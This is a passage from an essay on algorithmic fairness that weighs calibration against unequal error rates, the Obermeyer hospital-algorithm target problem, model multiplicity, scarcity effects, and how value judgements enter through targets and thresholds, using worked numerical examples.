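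For bail, the relevant fact might be how dangerous a defendant is now, whatever happens later. People from marginalised groups can look more dangerous than they are, for example because poor job prospects count as a risk factor, and a tool that relies on such evidence would wrongly detain more of their harmless members. This seems a real injustice, and calibration to arrest records would not reveal it. But nobody can directly observe how dangerous someone is, so it is hard to check whether a tool meets Grant's version of the requirement. ProPublica's error rates would not show this, because they count new arrests.

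### What unequal error rates reveal

According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Robert Long thinks that a fair procedure requires calibration and that differences in error rates, including false positive rates, are irrelevant to fairness. One reason to agree is that a group's false positive rate depends on people who are nowhere near the threshold. The invented tool's false positive rate in group A is 200 in 500, or 40%. Suppose that 1,000 very low-risk people join group A and the tool flags none of them. The rate falls to 200 in 1,500, or 13%, close to group B's 10%, even though the tool treats every original member of A exactly as before.

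Researchers call this infra-marginality, and it is a strong objection to using the rate as a definition of fairness. It also shows how an average can hide a burden, since two in five of the original blameless members are still wrongly flagged. Someone who cares about that burden should look at smaller groups, and perhaps at how much a flag harms their members, before deciding that the rate is irrelevant.

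Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argues that calibration is about what to believe, while fairness is about how to act. She would look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it may reveal how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, a tool used by courts, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.6 times the false negative rate, and for white defendants it was about half. That could mean the tool gave less weight to wrongful flags when defendants were Black.

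But the ratio can differ without any difference in priorities. In the coin case it is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, although the forecaster uses the same cut-off in both. The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from counts or rates. The invented tool makes as many wrong flags as misses in each group (200 of each in A and 80 of each in B), so the ratio of the counts is 1 in both, but the ratio of the rates is 1 in A and a quarter in B. Hellman treats an unequal ratio as possible evidence of unfairness, and given these examples, it is hard to claim much more.

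Error rates can also matter even if the forecast is fair. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a model by Chouldechova in which a high-risk label is worse for a person than a low-risk one, so unequal error rates do more harm to the disadvantaged group. The computer scientist Nathan Srebro similarly says that this group is "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm. Both complaints are about who is harmed by imperfect knowledge, and proving that the forecaster did her best doesn't resolve them.

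### Is calibration any better?

Hu argues that calibration can't make a score mean the same thing for everyone, as its defenders often say it does, because each person belongs to many groups. Suppose 200 members of A have a score of 50% and 100 of them have the outcome, and the same is true in B. The score is calibrated for both groups. But if the outcome occurs in 70 of the 100 men in A with that score and only 30 of the 100 women, it is hard to say that the score means a 50% chance for one of those women. Calibration for A and B doesn't determine whether to judge her as a member of A, as a woman, or as a member of some narrower group. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

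Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one could form a group of exactly the people it got wrong. Hu argues that the other measures have the same problem whenever someone uses them to judge fairness to an individual. The problem mostly doesn't arise for the coins, because each label gives the coin's own chance, whatever groups its holder belongs to. This may be why the coin case seems so clearly fair, and it is a reason to be cautious about applying the conclusion to real scores.

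Calibration can also conflict with ignoring group membership. Hedden imagines two rooms of unlabeled coins. Each coin in room A has a 10% chance of landing heads, and each coin in room B has a 30% chance. Calibrated scores must take the room into account. If he had to drop one requirement, Hedden would drop blindness to group membership. The diabetes models fitted by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues are a real example of this conflict. Without race as an input, the model gave a 1.15% risk to some Asian patients whose actual rate was close to 2%, so using it would have denied them a screening test they could expect to benefit from.

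Some philosophers conclude that calibration isn't a general requirement of fairness either. Loi and Heitz, in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022), argue that violating it is unfair only in some cases, so a verdict on one case doesn't settle others. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* also rejects calibration as a necessary condition, by comparing algorithmic decisions with those people make without algorithms.

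Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, takes the opposite view and calls it a mistake to think fairness is impossible. He argues that a procedure is fair if its predictions are equally reliable for every group, and withdraws his earlier defence of error rates as a measure of fairness. By this standard, the invented tool's flags are fair, but its clearances are unfair because they are less reliable in A than in B. Hinsch worries that if several measures were equally valid, firms could go "fairness shopping" and pick whichever suited their business.

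Hinsch's main argument is that institutions can't always be obliged to act on what people know about themselves. An airline passenger who knows he has no bomb can take the false positive rate as his own risk of a wrongful alarm. The security staff don't know that he is harmless, so before the scan they could estimate his risk only by multiplying that rate by the share of harmless passengers, which gives the false positive share. Once the scanner has flagged him, they should use that information too, as the false discovery rate does.

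That seems right about the staff's beliefs after an alarm, but it is less convincing about whether to install the scanner, which someone must decide before anyone has been through it. A blameless traveller can reasonably ask then how often it will stop people like him, and he can't learn that from the reliability of an alarm. The coin case is also a problem for Hinsch, because heads predictions are right 75% of the time in room A and 60% in room B. He would have to call the forecaster unfair or give up the claim that equal reliability is an indisputable requirement. He does add that a procedurally fair tool may still impose disproportionate burdens or worsen an unjust distribution, which is why unequal error rates matter to him.

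Even if philosophers agreed on a list of required measures, meeting them all wouldn't prove a tool fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that whatever finite list is chosen, groups can still differ in ways it doesn't cover.

After the coin case, I think it is very hard to maintain that fairness always requires equality on every measure. But the argument for a deliberate choice requires only two conflicting measures that each matter in the decision at hand. With COMPAS, a judge has reason to want scores she can rely on equally for all defendants, and defendants who would not reoffend have reason to object to a higher risk of detention. Someone still has to weigh those interests, whether or not every unequal measure is unfair.

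### Comparing like with like

Some philosophers, including Beigang (2023) in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, seek to reconcile the two kinds of measure. One natural way to attempt this is to compare only people who are alike in the respects that should affect the decision. This removes differences in the make-up of the groups, and so removes the gap in base rates that causes the conflict. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a similarly structured principle, which holds that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit and harm, regardless of morally arbitrary traits such as race.

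In the coin case, this removes the complaint, because a person with a 0.75 coin would get the same prediction in either room. For real decisions, though, people have to agree on which features justify unequal treatment and whether the records describe those features accurately.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue that the choice of measure depends on which of two assumptions about the data is true. If recorded differences are real ("what you see is what you get"), it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly. If the groups are really alike ("we're all equal"), differences between their records are distortions, and treating similar records similarly carries those distortions into the decision. In that case, the groups should have similar results overall. A method designed for one assumption can discriminate if the other is true.

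In the invented example, if the records are right, flagging equal numbers would mean flagging more blameless people in B or missing more true cases in A. If instead 500 people in each group really have the outcome, but the police detected only 200 of those in B, the tool's lower number of flags in B reflects poor detection. Some of its 80 "wrong" flags there may be right, so even the false positive rates in the table are unreliable.

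A difference can also be both real and unjust. If poverty has given one group more diabetes, a clinic that ignored the higher risk would leave more of that group undiagnosed. But a university might reasonably give less weight to exam results that reflect poor schooling. So the choice of measure depends on whether the decision will help the people concerned or add to their disadvantage, as well as on whether injustice caused the difference.

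Ordinary judgements of fairness seem to depend on such causes too. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined systems: one 88% accurate for both races, one 83% accurate for both, and one that kept the original 88% and 78%. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when they had no information about those models, but they often rated the system that kept the gap as fairer when the separate models differed.

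This is an odd preference, because 88% for both races is better for Race B and no worse for Race A. Perhaps participants doubted that such a system was achievable. Tong and colleagues report mixed evidence about causes. People accepted a gap more readily if they attributed it to the difficulty of the task than to skewed data collection, but they were especially likely to favour keeping a gap when it matched an imbalance in the training data. The participants came largely from a university engineering department, graduate dormitories and data-science groups on LinkedIn, so they may not represent the people such systems sort.

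### Levelling down

Even if a measure tracks something important, making it equal may not be good in itself. The best-known challenge to valuing equality in itself is the levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit posed in his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that reduced the better-off to the level of everyone else, and helped nobody, would make things better in one way. Parfit thought many people would find this hard to believe.

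Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell applied it to algorithms in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that many fairness methods reward a smaller gap however builders achieve it, and that in practice builders often do so by worsening performance for the better-served group. The worsened version of B's tool in the previous section is an extreme example.

Equalising can harm people in every group, as it did when the diabetes screening thresholds were set to equalise missed cases. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find the same problem with equal screening rates. The single 1.5% threshold selects 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients, so screening 85% of each group would again test too many White patients and too few Asian patients.

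However, equalising can worsen the overall result without levelling down. The same researchers simulated a city that pays for rides to court on a fixed budget, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average. The plan that got the most people to court produced 730 extra appearances and gave about 30% of the rides to Black residents. Giving them half of the rides reduced the extra appearances to 710. The loss of twenty appearances matters, but some people get rides that they would otherwise have missed, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply.

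Most egalitarians value other things besides equality, so they can reply that worsening B's tool would be better in one respect but still clearly wrong overall. Larry Temkin questions the objection's assumption that nothing can be better in any respect unless it is better for someone. He argues that if cruel people flourish while kind people suffer, that is bad even if a different distribution would benefit nobody. Other egalitarians care mainly about how people stand in relation to one another. An agency that works to make checks accurate for B but tolerates poor ones for A may be treating A's members as less important. That could be a wrong in itself, but making B's checks worse seems a poor way to show A's members respect.

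A more practical reply, which *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* attributes to Moritz Hardt and co-authors, is that a limit on error-rate disparities encourages deciders to collect better data. A lender that can't benefit from an accurate tool for B until it has an equally accurate one for A has a reason to improve the tool for A. The rule would then work through this incentive, and levelling down would be a sign that the incentive had failed.

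The main alternative is to care less about the gap and more about the people who do worst. Parfit called this the Priority View, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Suppose the agency using the invented tool has three options, each of which catches 60% of true cases in both groups.

| Option | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | Gap | Wrong flags in total |
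|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original tool | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 280 |
| Worsen B's tool | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 520 |
| Move staff from checking B's flags to checking A's | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 310 |

An agency that wanted the fewest wrong flags would keep the original tool, and one that cared only about closing the gap would make the tool worse for B. Moving the staff is best for the group with the higher error rate. It wrongly flags 50 fewer people in A but 80 more in B, so it is worth doing only if a wrong flag in A counts at least 1.6 times as much as one in B. The Priority View supports giving extra weight to the worse-off but doesn't specify how much. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead suggest minimum performance standards for every group, so that builders have to improve the tool where it does badly. If the maximum false positive rate were 30%, only moving the staff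 would meet the standard, but someone would have to justify choosing 30%.

Standards of this kind also address a complaint that equality does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about being treated worse than others, from non-comparative ones. A blameless person with a 40% chance of being wrongly flagged can object to that risk even if everyone else faces it too.

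The worst-off group is hard to identify from the table, because Parfit was concerned with how well people's lives go and the table contains only error rates. If a wrong flag means an afternoon of paperwork for most members of A but lost rent money for members of B, the Priority View may favour B despite its lower error rate. Group averages can also mislead, since the person whom a wrong flag hurts most may belong to the group that does better overall.

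## Which disparities can be removed without a trade-off

Some disparities come from problems such as a badly chosen target, and reducing them may not require giving up anything the system was meant to achieve. A common response to the impossibility results, that bias can only be chosen and never removed, is accurate for a system that already makes the best possible use of its data and budget. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Ben Green (2021) describes the two options that the results seem to leave reformers: prioritize one measure of fairness over the others, or balance several.

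### The frontier

Every achievable version of a system can be plotted on a graph, with its performance, such as accuracy, on one axis and its disparity on the other. Some versions are worse than another version on both axes. The rest form a boundary called the Pareto frontier, along which less disparity always means less accuracy. A system inside the frontier has some disparity that can be removed without losing accuracy, and a trade-off is forced only once the system reaches the frontier.

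For example, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with a fixed budget for rides to court, where 5,000 Black and 5,000 white residents have court dates. Each row of the table shows the most extra appearances the city can achieve with a given split.

| Share going to Black residents | Extra appearances, Black residents | Extra appearances, white residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 610 | 680 |
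| 30% | 220 | 510 | 730 |
| 50% | 355 | 355 | 710 |
| 70% | 430 | 190 | 620 |
| 90% | 470 | 50 | 520 |

Suppose the city wants as many appearances as possible and as even a split as possible. The 10% plan is then worse than the 30% plan on both counts, as are the 70% and 90% plans compared with the 50% plan. The city faces a trade-off only between the 30% and 50% plans, where an even split means 20 fewer appearances.

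A graph with two axes can show a trade-off between only two aims. Moving from the 10% plan to the 30% plan gets 150 more Black residents to court but 100 fewer white residents. The total and the balance both improve, but white residents are worse off. People who claim that an improvement involves no trade-off often leave out a loss of this kind.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, work out where the boundary lies for yes-or-no decisions that depend on a prediction. They consider every possible rule for turning the data about a person into a decision, including rules that treat groups differently. For a wide range of fairness measures, they prove that the best rules all estimate each person's probability of the outcome, then apply thresholds that may differ between groups. The position of the boundary depends on the population, the fairness measure, and what each result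 is worth to the decider and the decision subjects, but not on the technique used to build the system.

An auditor could therefore estimate the boundary from the spread of probabilities within each group, without building any rival models. That could be useful in court, where a firm may have to show that it had no less discriminatory alternative.

But not every system on the boundary is acceptable. Wilms and Heitz find that some of the best rules use upper limits. For instance, a lender might bring two groups' repayment rates together by approving people with a middling chance of repaying and refusing the safest applicants from the same group, which would be hard to defend to a safe applicant. The boundary itself can also move if the target, the data or the consequences of the decision change.

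### Correcting the target

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is a commercial tool that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines its use at a large academic hospital, with records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The tool scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims. Patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

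The tool did not use race as an input. It predicted the coming year's medical spending, and by that standard it was close to unbiased. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, subsequent spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But the researchers also had diagnoses and laboratory results. At the cut-off for automatic enrolment, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

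The scores forecast spending, and Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Even an accurate forecast would therefore understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients.

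To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure is a benchmark rather than the performance of a new tool, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year the tool was forecasting.

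In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of those selected | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
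| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The total-cost model is best only at identifying patients with high total costs, which these programmes don't mainly reduce. They work by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Predicting avoidable cost suits that purpose better, because the patients it selects account for more of the avoidable costs and more of the illness. It also selects 50% more Black patients. A hospital that used total cost for such a programme could therefore have reduced the disparity without a trade-off.

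The choice between the other two targets is harder. Predicting chronic conditions finds more illness and selects more Black patients, but it misses some of the avoidable costs. Since the number of places is fixed, any change of target takes places from some patients. Taking those places away is easier to defend here than in the ride example, because the programme is meant for people with the greatest need.

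Human review did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, barely more than the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. That result comes from a test, not from use in hospitals. When the study came out, the researchers and the manufacturer were planning to add the improvements to a later version. NIHCM, the health-care foundation that funded the study, reports that the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from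 other health algorithms.

This kind of repair requires a better record of the outcome being predicted. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues had such a record for diabetes because everyone in the survey they used had a blood test. When they trained a model on doctors' diagnoses instead, it underestimated the risk in every group, and by more for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients than for white patients. Courts have no comparable way to measure who has committed a crime.

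Even without a better target, builders can sometimes limit the damage by leaving out some inputs, a proposal by Zanger-Tishler and co-authors that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe. A tool that has to predict spending as a stand-in for medical need can predict need better by using only signs of current health and ignoring past spending, which partly reflects access to care.

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone (2025) argues more broadly that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because accuracy is always relative to a target. For example, an employer might score applicants by how closely they resemble its current staff. If it hired those staff unfairly, a correction could make the tool less accurate at measuring resemblance but more accurate at predicting who would do the job well.

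The hospital data support Cofone on this, since the model that was worst at finding cost was best at finding illness. But it doesn't follow, as he also argues, that fairness can't conflict with accuracy when the fairness measure is itself about accuracy, as equal error rates are. The worsened version of the invented tool in an earlier section had equal error rates for A and B, but it correctly sorted only 60% of B's members instead of 84%. A correct target removes one source of disparity, but a real trade-off may remain.

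### Searching among equally accurate models

Even with a good target, past cases seldom point to a single best model. Builders choose the type of model, its inputs and its settings, and training often involves some randomness. Many of the resulting models make about the same number of errors, but on different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. If the models differ in their disparities, a builder can pick the one with the smallest disparity without losing accuracy.

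The hypothetical tool makes 560 errors: 200 wrong flags and 200 missed cases in A, and 80 of each in B. Suppose another model makes 150 wrong flags in A and 130 in B, and misses the same number of cases. It also makes 560 errors, but the gap in false positive rates falls from 30 points to about 14. The agency loses no accuracy, but the 50 additional members of B who are wrongly flagged are worse off.

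If the total number of errors stays the same, removing a wrong flag in group A must add an error elsewhere. Only a more accurate model could wrongly flag fewer of A's members without wrongly flagging more of group B's or missing more true cases.

Such a model is sometimes achievable. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite tests in which leading speech-recognition systems made twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers, probably because the training data included too few Black speakers. There is no reason to expect one race's speech to be harder to transcribe than another's. Collecting more recordings of Black speakers costs money, but it needn't make the system worse for anyone.

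The most encouraging evidence from public policy comes from Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. They studied four problems in which an organisation can act on only a limited number of cases:

- A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail.
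- San Jose, California, had too few inspectors to check every apartment building each year.
- El Salvador's education ministry had limited funds to help pupils who might drop out.
- A hypothetical programme would advise 1,000 American school projects that were at risk of missing their crowdfunding goals.

The researchers measured disparity by comparing the share of true cases that a model caught in each group. The models they would otherwise have chosen had large gaps in all four settings. In the Kansas data, the share was about 50% higher for white people than for non-white people.

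In a first experiment on the Kansas data, every unadjusted model had a significant disparity, so the researchers concluded that comparing disparities when choosing a model would not be enough. Instead, they set a separate threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on one period's data so that the model caught an equal share of true cases in each group and the list stayed the same length, then tested them on a later period. Disparities shrank substantially, and in all four settings the share of places that went to true cases changed by no more than one percentage point.

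Rodolfa and colleagues think accuracy fell so little partly because the lists were short. On a short list, the last person to get a place and the first to miss out are both likely to be true cases. Suppose an organisation with 500 places removes 50 people from one group who each have a 52% chance of being a true case, and replaces them with 50 from another group who each have a 50% chance. On average, the list loses only one true case, so its accuracy hardly changes. But there is still a trade-off between people, because on average 26 who needed help lose their places and 25 others who needed it gain one.

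The researchers expect a larger trade-off where programmes reach further down the list, or where the data are much less informative about one group. Results were less stable for smaller groups, such as Hispanic people in the Kansas data. All four problems involved allocating limited help or attention, and the study equalised only one measure, so it is weak evidence about bail decisions.

Wilms and Heitz's proof that the best rules use different thresholds for different groups may help explain why such a simple adjustment performed as well as more complicated methods. They also give an example of a training method that ended up doing this without access to group membership. A search for a less unequal model can therefore lead indirectly to separate thresholds that no one openly set.

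### Changing the decision

So far, the number of places and the consequences of a flag have been fixed. Changing them can do more than improving the model.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, analyse how scarcity affects disparities when an agency serves people strictly in order of priority. Suppose groups X and Y each have 100 people who need housing, and the most urgent category contains 40 people from X and 10 from Y. With 200 places, everyone gets one. With 125, the agency houses the urgent cases and half of the remaining people in each group, which is 70% of X and 55% of Y. With 50, it houses 40% of X and 10% of Y. The ratio of X's housing rate to Y's has grown from 1 to 4, although the ranking hasn't changed and the agency treats everyone in a category alike. If all 50 urgent cases had come from X, nobody in Y would have been housed.

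Moon and Guha prove that under strict ranking such ratios can grow without limit as resources shrink. They also study an alternative that gives each category a fixed share of the places, which keeps the ratio the same as places run out, unless some category has more places than people. But the agency will then house some less urgent cases while more urgent ones wait, and only increasing the supply of places helps both groups.

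Increasing supply and improving prediction both cost money. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) points out that an agency could spend some of its modelling budget on helping more people, even if it then became slightly worse at identifying the neediest. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that this shift in spending does more good under certain conditions.

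An agency can also change what happens to the people it flags. A court that predicts who will miss a hearing could offer those defendants a ride instead of detaining them. A wrong flag would then waste a fare rather than put someone in jail. The false positive rates might still be just as unequal, but the errors would do far less harm. The Kansas county did something similar when it used predictions of jail bookings to plan mental health support.

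In some cases, it may be better not to act on predictions at all. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk.

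If they are right, making COMPAS's error rates more equal would improve a practice that courts should mostly give up. Their conclusion relies on how people value hypothetical harms, which others could dispute. It also applies to detention based on any prediction of risk, including a judge's own, so a court that dropped the tool but detained as many people would still face the same objection.

### Fairness as a property of institutions

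Green argues generally for looking beyond the tool. He calls the usual approach "formal" because it is limited to whether a decision treats similar people similarly when it is made. Admitting students purely on grades and test scores can meet that standard, even if unequal schooling produced the differences between applicants. Green's "substantive" approach draws on work in law and philosophy about ending social hierarchies. He recommends reducing both the social inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm to people it goes against.

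Green says that reducing social inequality and making consequences milder escapes the impossibility of fairness, but the two reforms work differently. Less social inequality could bring base rates closer together, and equal base rates are one of the theorem's exceptions. With milder consequences, the measures still conflict, but people have less reason to care which one the agency violates.

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes the decision, including the organisation, its staff, the people it judges and the society around them. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, for example, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, for a reason that an audit of the scores alone would not have found. According to the research he cites, judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their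 bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities. Within a single county, releases increased similarly for both groups.

Narayanan's example from business is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had considered efficiency and cost. A journalistic investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to have a home in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan infers that segregation, income differences and shopping patterns had shaped the results, and he considers the results unjust because they perpetuate those inequalities. But he thinks no definition of fairness can establish how much of that history Amazon must make up for, or who should decide. He argues that those questions belong to democratic politics, by which he means public debate as well as elections.

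The example is a good one because better statistics might not have helped. Amazon could have perfectly forecast the cost of serving every neighbourhood and still drawn the same delivery map. But looking at the institution does not remove the trade-off, because delivering to more neighbourhoods would presumably cost more, and someone would have to decide how much Amazon should spend.

"Category error" also seems too strong. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital tool's faulty target by comparing patients with equal scores, and they tested a change to the tool as a remedy. Narayanan accepts that fairness measures can be useful for diagnosis. He also lists a few cases in which companies or governments responded to a discriminatory algorithm, such as a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned. He objects mainly to treating equality on these measures as the goal, and that objection still holds.

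In practice, the person making the decision often can't carry out the reform. A judge deciding bail can't create a ride service or change how the police patrol. The maker of a hospital tool can change its target but can't hire more nurses. In the meantime, a modest improvement may be the only help available to people subject to the existing system. Some critics worry that modest improvements delay deeper reform, but Narayanan acknowledges that this is hard to test.

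Still, the limits one person faces usually come from someone else's decisions. The judge has no rides to offer because a legislature or a county did not pay for any. We can reasonably ask the judge to use the available options well, and ask whoever sets the budget why there are so few.

Even a better option can leave a limited resource to distribute. The Kansas programme had room for 500 people, whatever thresholds it used. In the simulated city, a larger budget would get more people to court, but someone would still have to decide who went without a ride unless the budget covered everyone who needed one.

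## Unnoticed and deliberate value choices

When a city can't afford to give everyone a ride to court, some people won't get one. Officials might compare several ways of dividing the rides and pick one. Or they might buy software that ranks residents by the cost of each extra appearance, and never ask who ends up at the bottom of the list. A trade-off is deliberate if someone compared the options and chose between them, and unnoticed if the system's design settles it without anyone considering it.

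Many real cases fall somewhere between. Suppose an agency uses the invented tool from the earlier sections, which wrongly flags 40% of the blameless people in group A and 10% of those in group B. The agency's managers could stand in any of four relations to that gap:

- **Unnoticed:** nobody has calculated the rates for each group.
- **Foreseen but not intended:** the managers know about the gap and regret it, but they want to catch fraud and go ahead without looking for an alternative.
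- **Known but concealed:** the managers know about the gap and hide it, for instance by publishing only the false discovery rate, which is 40% in both groups.
- **Deliberate:** the managers compare the tool with other options, such as moving staff to check more of A's flags, and decide to keep it.

A concealed choice can look the same to outsiders as an unnoticed one. Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* that an employer could choose a target variable because it correlates with race or gender, and that this motive would be hard to prove if the variable looked neutral.

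Developers and managers in the same organisation may also notice different things. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for comparing targets, developers often take the target as given and concentrate on data quality and accuracy, while managers do not understand what the choice of target does or do not know that anyone made one. The effect of the choice may be visible only to people who have no authority to change it, and may never be reported to those who do.

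### Where values enter

Value choices enter at six points at least, and each has an easy way of going unnoticed.

| Point | What someone has to settle | How it can go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which recorded outcome stands for the goal | The team predicts whatever it has data on |
| Data | Whose cases the model learns from | The team uses the records it already holds |
| Groups compared | Where to look for disparities | An audit checks sex and race separately but never together |
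| Measure | Which errors to count | The software reports overall accuracy by default |
| Threshold | How many wrong flags are worth one more true case | The software flags everyone above 50% |
| Deployment | Whether to use the system, and for what | An agency reuses scores built for another purpose |

*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes how a bank's need to choose borrowers becomes a prediction task when someone defines "creditworthiness" as the probability of a missed payment and decides which facts about a person the model may use. Passi and Barocas were able to watch such a decision being made because one of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American e-commerce firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected details of people with poor or short credit histories who wanted a car loan, and sold those details to car dealers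 as "leads".

CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The staff agreed that a good lead was one the dealer could finance, and since dealers had different rules, the task became to match each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them. That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team turned to credit scores instead, but it had these for only about 100,000 people, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers. The business analysts then suggested, based on market analysis and to some extent word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chance of a loan. The task became to predict whether someone's score was above or below 500, which spared the data scientist much of the work of reconciling the ranges.

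These two versions of the project would have treated people differently. Matching gives nearly everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it reproduces whatever prejudices the dealers' past decisions contain. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never reach a dealer, even though dealers may have lent to people like them before, but dealers might have to consider some people above it whom they would usually have passed over. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is obviously better. They report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of either, and that the cost and availability of data had far more influence.

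The models did little better than chance on people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project, so this cut-off never kept anyone from a loan. This is also only one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in other projects there. Still, it shows that people can make an engineering choice deliberately without noticing that it involves a trade-off between people. The staff knowingly chose 500 to simplify the data, but they overlooked its effect on the people below it.

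Data and comparison groups can hide a trade-off for much longer. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson gives the example of the sleeping drug Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. On her account, the clinical trials used male metabolism as the standard and did not account for the average difference between the sexes. Treating everyone as one kind of patient probably seemed like an ordinary scientific simplification. Two decades later, research on sleep aids and driving found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and that many still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

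Testing doesn't always catch such mistakes. Passi and Barocas note that if arrest records misrepresent crime in the same way in both the training data and the test data, the test results will look fine. Testers would need another source of information even to suspect a problem.

Johnson also discusses a deliberate choice by the statisticians James Johndrow and Kristian Lum, who designed a method for making predictions of re-arrest independent of race. They chose to equalise the distribution of scores between Black and white defendants because arrest records are biased and nobody has data on actual crime. They were open about this and left "policymakers and ethicists" to judge the choice. Johnson approves of building in an explicit ethical choice but doubts that this one generalises. Women commit fewer crimes than men, for instance, so equalising scores between them would probably be a mistake.

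### The value in a threshold

The value judgement is easiest to measure in a threshold. Suppose that a tool's scores are calibrated, so that a person with a score of s has the outcome with probability s. Let c(FP) be the cost of a false positive, or wrong flag, and c(FN) the cost of a false negative, or missed case, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − s, so its expected cost is (1 − s) × c(FP). Leaving the person alone is a mistake with probability s, so its expected cost is s × c(FN). Flagging is the cheaper option when

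s × c(FN) > (1 − s) × c(FP)

which rearranges to

s > c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

The right-hand side is the threshold t that minimises expected cost. Solving for the cost ratio gives c(FN)/c(FP) = (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.2 therefore makes sense only if a missed case is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as bad as a wrong flag.

If 1,000 people each score 0.25, flagging them all produces 750 wrong flags, and flagging none misses 250 cases. If a missed case is four times as bad as a wrong flag, those 250 missed cases are as bad as 1,000 wrong flags, so flagging everyone is better. If the 1,000 people each score 0.15 instead, flagging them all produces 850 wrong flags, and flagging none misses 150 cases, which are as bad as 600 wrong flags, so flagging no one is better.

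| Threshold | A missed case counts as | Possible origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | about 66 wrong flags | The diabetes screening rule described earlier |
| 0.2 | 4 wrong flags | |
| 0.5 | 1 wrong flag | A common software default |
| 0.91 | a tenth of a wrong flag | Blackstone's maxim that ten guilty people should escape rather than one innocent suffer |

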